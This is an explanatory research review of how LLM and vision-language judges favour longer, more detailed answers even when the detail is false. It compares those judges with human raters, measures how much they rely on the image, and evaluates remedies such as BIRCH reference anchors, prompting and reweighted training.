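On overall quality, the judges' average was 71.0% and the human average was 67.8%. Part of this gap may come from ties, which people declared much more often than the judges did. Each human tie pulls the human average toward 50%, and without those ties it rises to about 70%.

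Mikhailov and colleagues also found that when people declared a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. *AudioJudge* (2025) reports that when people had rated two spoken answers equal, every judge tested preferred the longer one. These results are better evidence of a bias, since people saw no difference worth deciding on. The evidence is not conclusive, because people might also have leaned toward the longer answer if forced to choose.

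When the two answers differed in length by less than 25%, judges and people chose the longer one almost equally often on overall quality (a difference of −0.2 points). When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that content varies with length, so the larger difference could reflect a stronger preference among judges for information, length or both. The smaller difference is little evidence about informativeness, because they did not record which answer was more informative.

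The human preferences used as the standard also vary. Averaged over the five criteria, people chose the longer answer 54% of the time in English and 77% in Hindi. The same judges therefore scored +7.5 in English and −2.8 in Hindi. Only one person labelled each pair, and the answers and tasks differed between languages, so the difference may have little to do with the languages themselves. Still, whether a judge looks biased may depend on which annotators it is compared with.

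*Flex-Judge* (2025) presents two small judge models whose length preferences on the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark were closer to those of human annotators than GPT-4V's and Gemini's were.

### True detail and false detail

Automated judges that prefer detail depart from human choice mainly when the detail is false. Kapur and colleagues' participants preferred a 28-word description of the Labrador that mentioned the sofa and slipper to a 28-word one that didn't, so a judge with the same preference agrees with them. But annotators who could see the photograph rejected an answer containing an invented name for a park, so a judge that accepts that answer departs from human choice.

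People do not always reject false detail, however. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions correctly or with deliberate errors, in about 50 or 100 words. Minor errors were mostly made-up names and wrong numbers, while major errors included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The judges were 377 crowd workers, two language models, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts.

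Wu and Aji report Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of *d* points implies a winning chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). The table shows the expected share of comparisons won by the correct answer, calculated from their ratings with this formula.

| Correct answer against | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor error, same length | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
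| Several minor errors, same length | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Several major errors, same length | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Several minor errors, twice as long | 41% | 51% | 35% | 32% |
| Several major errors, twice as long | 42% | 69% | 79% | 60% |

At equal length, every group favoured the correct answer, though crowd workers did so only slightly. When the false answer was twice as long, crowd workers preferred it even if its errors were major. Experts still preferred the short correct answer when the errors were major, but were evenly split when they were minor. Both models preferred the longer answer when its errors were minor.

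The expert ratings are rough because they come from only 200 comparisons. The longer answers differed in content as well as length, so the last two rows cannot separate the two biases. Still, those rows make it unlikely that people in general have no informativeness bias, and the crowd workers would probably have shown one.

Whether evaluators check answers against a source seems to matter more than whether they are human. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers had the source text and were told to mark summaries down for including anything that was not in it. They gave low scores to some news summaries that contained facts missing from the article, although those facts may well have been true. Still, they sometimes accepted an inaccuracy for the sake of better coverage. In one example, which the researchers chose to show this conflict, four labelers preferred a broader summary with a false claim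 and three preferred an accurate one that missed the main point.

No study here has asked people to choose between true and false detail in image descriptions of equal length. Kapur and colleagues have most of the materials. They took 37 composites they had checked for errors and had GPT-4o-mini make one detail in each false. The mean rank worsened from 17.1 to 30.9 but was still slightly better than the average for verbose descriptions across the whole dataset. This suggests that CLIPScore might often rank a detailed description with one error above a vague one with none. Showing people the same pairs at matched lengths would reveal whether they rank them the same way.

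## Why do judges choose detailed answers that are wrong, and what reduces this?

A vision-language judge receives the image with the two answers, so it should be able to reject a false detail. Zou and colleagues measured how much the image helps. Their image reliance score is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy with only the question and answers.

### How much does the picture help?

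The table gives accuracy in per cent and the score in percentage points.

| Judge | *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, without → with image | Score | *VL-RewardBench*, without → with image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 → 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 → 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.94 → 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 → 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 62.46 → 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 → 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 → 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 → 44.76 | 2.13 |
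| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 → 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 → 48.83 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 → 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 → 56.01 | 1.88 |

The score Zou and colleagues use measures how much the image changes a judge's accuracy, not how many verdicts it changes, so their conclusion that judges are "nearly blind" to images is too strong. Using the image may lead a judge to get more correctness-driven pairs right but more informativeness-driven pairs wrong, leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged.

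Something like this does seem to happen. For every judge and on both benchmarks, image reliance was higher on correctness-driven pairs than on informativeness-driven ones. Removing the image also raised informativeness bias (IB), by up to 18.6 points. Zou and colleagues present these as two findings, but they are the same finding, because IB is the difference between the two subset accuracies:

rise in IB without the image = image reliance on correctness-driven pairs − image reliance on informativeness-driven pairs

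Suppose a judge had both GPT-4o's overall score of 0.99 on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and the largest rise in IB, 18.6 points. Seeing the image would then raise its accuracy by about 13.6 points on correctness-driven pairs and lower it by about 5.0 points on the rest, so its judgements would still depend substantially on the image.

An image can also change models' verdicts without bringing them closer to human judgements. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to label phrases in 200 sentences as literal or figurative and to ignore any picture. Adding a picture changed about 20% of the labels, whether or not the picture matched the sentence, while agreement with people stayed at about 54%. Similar instability may account for some of the changed verdicts in Zou and colleagues' test, but it would not explain why IB rose for every judge.

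When Zou and colleagues removed the image, informativeness bias rose, which suggests that a judge relies on richness when it cannot check the answer against the image. They also argue the reverse, that the bias pulls the judge's attention away from the image. To show this, researchers would have to keep the image and change the richness of the answer.

### Do newer judges use the picture?

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on questions written to require the picture. The judge scores a single answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after the researchers have blacked out the picture, deleted the question or done both. The measure is the fall in the score as a share of the largest possible fall:

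(original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

Any rise in score counts as zero. An answer whose score drops from 9 to 7 gives 2/8, or 0.25. A good judge should come close to 1, since nobody can confirm an answer about a missing picture.

| Judge | Picture blacked out | Question deleted | Both | Unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
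| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

At GPT-5.1's rate, an answer that first scored 9 would still score about 7.4 with both the question and the picture removed. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores a lot when the picture was missing, but much less when only the question was missing.

In one example, the answer compared totals in a scanned financial report. When Lee and colleagues replaced the report with a photograph of elephants, the judge wrote that the picture was unrelated but that this did not matter, and assessed only whether the answer was internally consistent.

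Forcing the judge to give a number could exaggerate the problem, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges that could decline to score. GPT-5 mini declined in nearly half the cases with missing inputs, but in the remaining cases its average fell from 0.22 to 0.15, so it penalised the missing inputs even less. The test also scores answers one at a time, so it measures how much a judge neglects the picture, not whether it prefers the richer of two answers.

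Training data may be one source of this neglect. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on each of three sets of preferences between answers about images. The models picked the preferred answer in 91.4% of new pairs from the set they had trained on. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, so the wording of the answers was nearly enough to predict the preference. On pairs from the other two sets, the accuracy of the models trained with images fell to 68.1%.

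When the researchers balanced the test pairs so that preferred answers were longer no more often than rejected ones, text-only models remained highly accurate, so length was not their main clue. In one dataset, POVID, the rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted, often as description that the question did not ask for. Models trained on it learned to associate irrelevant description with bad answers. This shortcut penalises detailed answers, so a model that neglects the picture does not have to develop informativeness bias. Whether it favours or penalises detail depends on which answers are preferred in its training data.

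### What does an explanation do to a verdict?

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges a picture, a question and one short answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then kept the picture and answer the same but added an explanation supporting the answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, on charts, medical images and pictures that models tend to describe falsely. The table shows the percentage of answers that judges rejected.

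| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, without → with explanation | Right answers rejected, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 → 67.7 | 9.5 → 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 → 38.5 | 22.6 → 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 → 27.1 | 9.5 → 8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 → 33.0 | 6.1 → 7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6 → 17.7 | 20.7 → 4.8 |
| Average of 14 judges | 42.4 → 29.7 | 23.3 → 12.6 |

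On average, an explanation made judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but did not clearly change their ability to tell them apart. Replacing the pictures with blank ones usually reduced that ability, with or without explanations, so the judges were still using the pictures. An explanation seems to lower the standard an answer has to meet rather than distract the judge from the picture.

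Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna went against the trend, though Luna showed the effect on a separate set of questions. The changes for individual judges are uncertain because there were only 96 wrong answers.

Cai, Wang and colleagues also tried generic explanations that had the form of an argument but no content about the question. These made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. Unless the generic explanations were much shorter than the real ones, judges accepted answers because of the real explanations' specific content rather than their added length.

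### Does the judge know better?

Zou and colleagues write that judges choose a more detailed wrong answer even when they can give the right one themselves. In one of their examples, Phi-4-multimodal compared two answers to a request for a meticulously detailed description of a photograph of a cat on a black laptop. It preferred the description that wrongly called the laptop silver, and its explanation listed the silver colour among the details that the other answer had missed. When the researchers asked Phi-4 to describe the photograph, it wrote that the laptop was black.

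GPT-4o made a similar mistake with a photograph of an open book. The question was what is written at the top of the left page. The correct answer gave only the title printed there. The longer answer gave a photo caption instead and placed the title on the right page. GPT-4o chose the longer answer and repeated in its explanation that the title was on the right, although it read the left page correctly when asked directly.

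Both explanations treat the false detail as a fact about the picture, so in these cases the judge probably failed to check the claim, rather than finding it false and valuing the extra detail more. However, a model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its verdict.

Zou and colleagues give examples but no rate, so their results do not show how often a judge that can answer the question still picks the wrong answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring this, using 70 easy questions, each paired with a deliberately wrong answer. The judges answered 93.2% of the questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers without an explanation but only 77% with a persuasive one, which means they accepted the other 23%. Questions the judges could not answer can account for at most about 7 of those 23 percentage points. So when the explanation was persuasive, judges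 accepted a wrong answer to a question they could answer in at least 16% of cases.

*S2J* (2025) calls the same kind of failure a "solve-to-judge gap" and reports that models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve. None of these rates isolates cases where the judge chose the more detailed of two answers. Researchers could measure the rate for those cases by asking Zou and colleagues' judges every question in the correctness-driven subset directly.

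In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) found that ten open models recovered from a false statement less often when they had an image than when they had a written description of it. The models write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers inserted one false sentence at the start of that reasoning, for example that a black cap is red, and used only questions that the model otherwise answered correctly. With everyday photographs, the models still gave the right answer 50% of the time on average, compared with 86% when a written description replaced the photograph. The gap was smaller for charts (69% against 79%) and for maths problems (78% against 87%).

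The models that repeated the false claim almost never questioned it, even though they had attended to the relevant object. That attention also counts against the idea that the text simply draws attention away from the picture. The parallel with judging is imperfect because the false sentence was in the model's own reasoning, not in someone else's answer. When Lyu and colleagues moved it into the user's message, some models recovered more often and others less. But if models check text against text more reliably than text against pictures, a judge should do better when the relevant parts of the picture are described in words.

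### Three ways to put the picture into words

Zou and colleagues compared three methods of doing this. In each, the same model writes a text about the picture and then judges the two answers, given that text, the question and the picture.

The simplest remedy to try is captioning the picture first. This changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction for all eight judges on both benchmarks. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and the model writes it without information about which details the answers will mention. In the park example, the caption left out whether the park's name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented name.

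In the second method, the judge answers the question itself and compares the candidates with its own answer. This corrected the verdicts on the cat and the book, but the judge also began to reject true details that its own answer had left out. When asked about a car's make, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered Volkswagen. It then rejected a fuller answer for suggesting that the car was electric or hybrid, although a charging cable was visible in the photograph.

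The judge's own answer can also be wrong. When Llama-3.2-90B was asked which country a map highlights, it named only New Zealand, so it rejected an answer that included Australia, which was also highlighted. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes the same weakness in programming tasks, where an optimiser repeatedly used the judge's verdicts to improve candidate programs. For one task, the judge's own program passed two-thirds of the hidden checks and failed the rest because it accepted badly formed input. In one of two runs, the candidates' pass rate also settled at two-thirds.

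The third method, BIRCH, is Zou and colleagues' own. It builds the reference from the candidates:

1. The judge compares each candidate with the picture, corrects errors, and removes claims that the picture does not support, with a note explaining why.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one text, the anchor, keeping the true details of both.
3. It compares the original candidates with the anchor and picks the better one.

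A good anchor for the cat photograph would include the laptop's black colour and the cat's pricked ears. The judge could then identify "silver" as wrong without penalising the detail about the ears.

The table gives GPT-4o's results on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, with accuracy in per cent and informativeness bias (IB) and length bias (LB) in percentage points.

| GPT-4o's reference | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, richer answer preferred | Accuracy, poorer answer preferred | IB | LB |
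|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Its own answer | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 | 16.9 |
| BIRCH anchor | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 20.3 |

Judging against its own answer made GPT-4o less biased but slightly less accurate. BIRCH improved accuracy in both subsets and raised overall accuracy for all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was wrong on more than half of the correctness-driven pairs.

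### Why does BIRCH work better?

The earlier model of a judge helps explain the difference. In it, *q* is the share of pairs the judge verifies, and *r* is how often it picks the richer answer in the rest. When GPT-4o used its own answer, *q* stayed at about 0.12 and *r* fell from 0.83 to 0.78. These estimates suggest that the method hardly helped GPT-4o recognise the right answer and mostly made it less likely to pick the richer answer in pairs it didn't verify, which fits the rejected Volkswagen answer.

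BIRCH had the opposite effect, and the pattern is the same for all five judges with published subset accuracies.

| Judge | *q*, without → with BIRCH | *r*, without → with BIRCH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.19 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.12 → 0.37 | 0.80 → 0.79 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 0.14 → 0.29 | 0.77 → 0.76 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.08 → 0.16 | 0.66 → 0.66 |

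BIRCH roughly doubled or tripled the share of pairs that judges verified, but barely changed their preference for the richer answer in the remaining pairs. So it seems to reduce informativeness bias by leaving fewer pairs in which judges fall back on richness. These estimates are as rough as the earlier ones, but *r* is strikingly stable across five quite different judges.

The instructions for the anchor may help keep *r* high. When both candidates make the same point, the judge must keep the version that is more accurate but also more comprehensive, creative and detailed. The resulting anchor will tend to resemble the more detailed answer, except where the judge has caught a mistake.

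The method also depends on how many mistakes the judge catches. Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 score the correctness of anchors and original answers. The originals averaged 3.10 and 3.21, while anchors averaged 3.74 from LLaVA-1.5-13B and 4.38 from Gemini-2.5-Flash. This fits the larger accuracy gains for stronger models. However, GPT-5 was itself acting as a judge and may favour the fuller text of an anchor.

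### Failures and cost

Zou and colleagues report two failures of BIRCH, one at each stage. In the first, a bar chart shows that a TikTok star had 5,200 million likes. One candidate gives that number, while the other gives 5.2 million and describes the chart at some length. GPT-4o put 5.2 million into the anchor and then chose the wrong answer because it matched the anchor. An uncorrected error in the anchor can do more harm than it would without BIRCH, because the judging prompt describes the anchor as "reliable and accurate".

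In the second case, the question asks what fills the balloon a boy is holding. The anchor was sound and contained the needed information in words, but the judge still preferred a longer answer that never said what was inside the balloon.

BIRCH needs one extra model call per comparison. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on a single GPU, this nearly doubled the average time per pair, from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds. The increase could be larger for long answers, because the judge has to write out both corrected answers and the merged one.

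### Better prompts and better training

Simpler remedies change only the prompt. Lee and colleagues instructed judges to inspect the question, picture and answer in turn before scoring. On their measure of overall reliability, which has a maximum of 1, GPT-5 mini rose from 0.612 to 0.645 and Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.660 to 0.726. The judges became better at detecting missing or mismatched inputs, but also less stable when a change should not have mattered.

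Cai, Wang and colleagues found that telling judges to be conservative raised their rejection of persuasively explained wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. The results varied widely, and the conservative instruction slightly lowered rejection for one model. Prompts can also make models overcorrect. When Lyu and colleagues prompted models to check the inserted sentence, the models began to "correct" true statements as well.

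Training is slower to set up but may go further. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of recovering from a false statement, and the habit of checking carried over to a wording that was not in the training examples. Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only copy of the reward model alongside the main one and gave each pair of answers the weight

text-only model's error / (main model's error + text-only model's error)

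If the text-only model's error on a pair is 0.9 and the main model's is 0.3, the weight is 0.75. If the text-only error is 0.1 instead, the weight is 0.25. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the picture is needed. Its accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on the other datasets and fell by about one point on the dataset it trained on. Neither study measured IB, so it is unknown how much such training would reduce it.

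### Do the two biases fall together?

BIRCH leaves about as much informativeness bias as equalising answer lengths does. For GPT-4o on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, IB is 44.8 with BIRCH and 44.6 after equalisation, and the two results are also within five points of each other for Gemini-2.5-Flash and Llama-3.2-90B. The comparison is approximate, because equalisation discarded some pairs while BIRCH kept them all. BIRCH also improved accuracy, which this comparison doesn't measure. Zou and colleagues did not report combining the two methods. If equalisation mainly removes the effect of length and BIRCH mainly helps the judge to verify answers, using both could leave less bias than either alone.

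GPT-4o's informativeness bias (IB) and length bias (LB) did not fall proportionally, and they can move in opposite directions. Replacing the model's own answer with a BIRCH anchor reduces IB by 4.1 points but increases LB by 3.4, which should not happen if LB is only a by-product of IB. Both changes are small but slightly exceed a margin of error of about three points.

A likely reason is that longer answers more often contain something missing from the judge's own answer, so that method penalises them whether they are right or wrong. BIRCH restores credit for true details, which benefits long answers.

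Lee and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by comparing answers that differed in length but not in information, as other researchers had done with text judges. They took 200 answers to questions about pictures, added redundant sentences by hand, and had five vision-language judges compare each answer with its longer version in both orders. Some judges strongly favoured the longer version. For those judges, length itself seems to affect the choice, and a remedy aimed only at false detail would not remove that effect.
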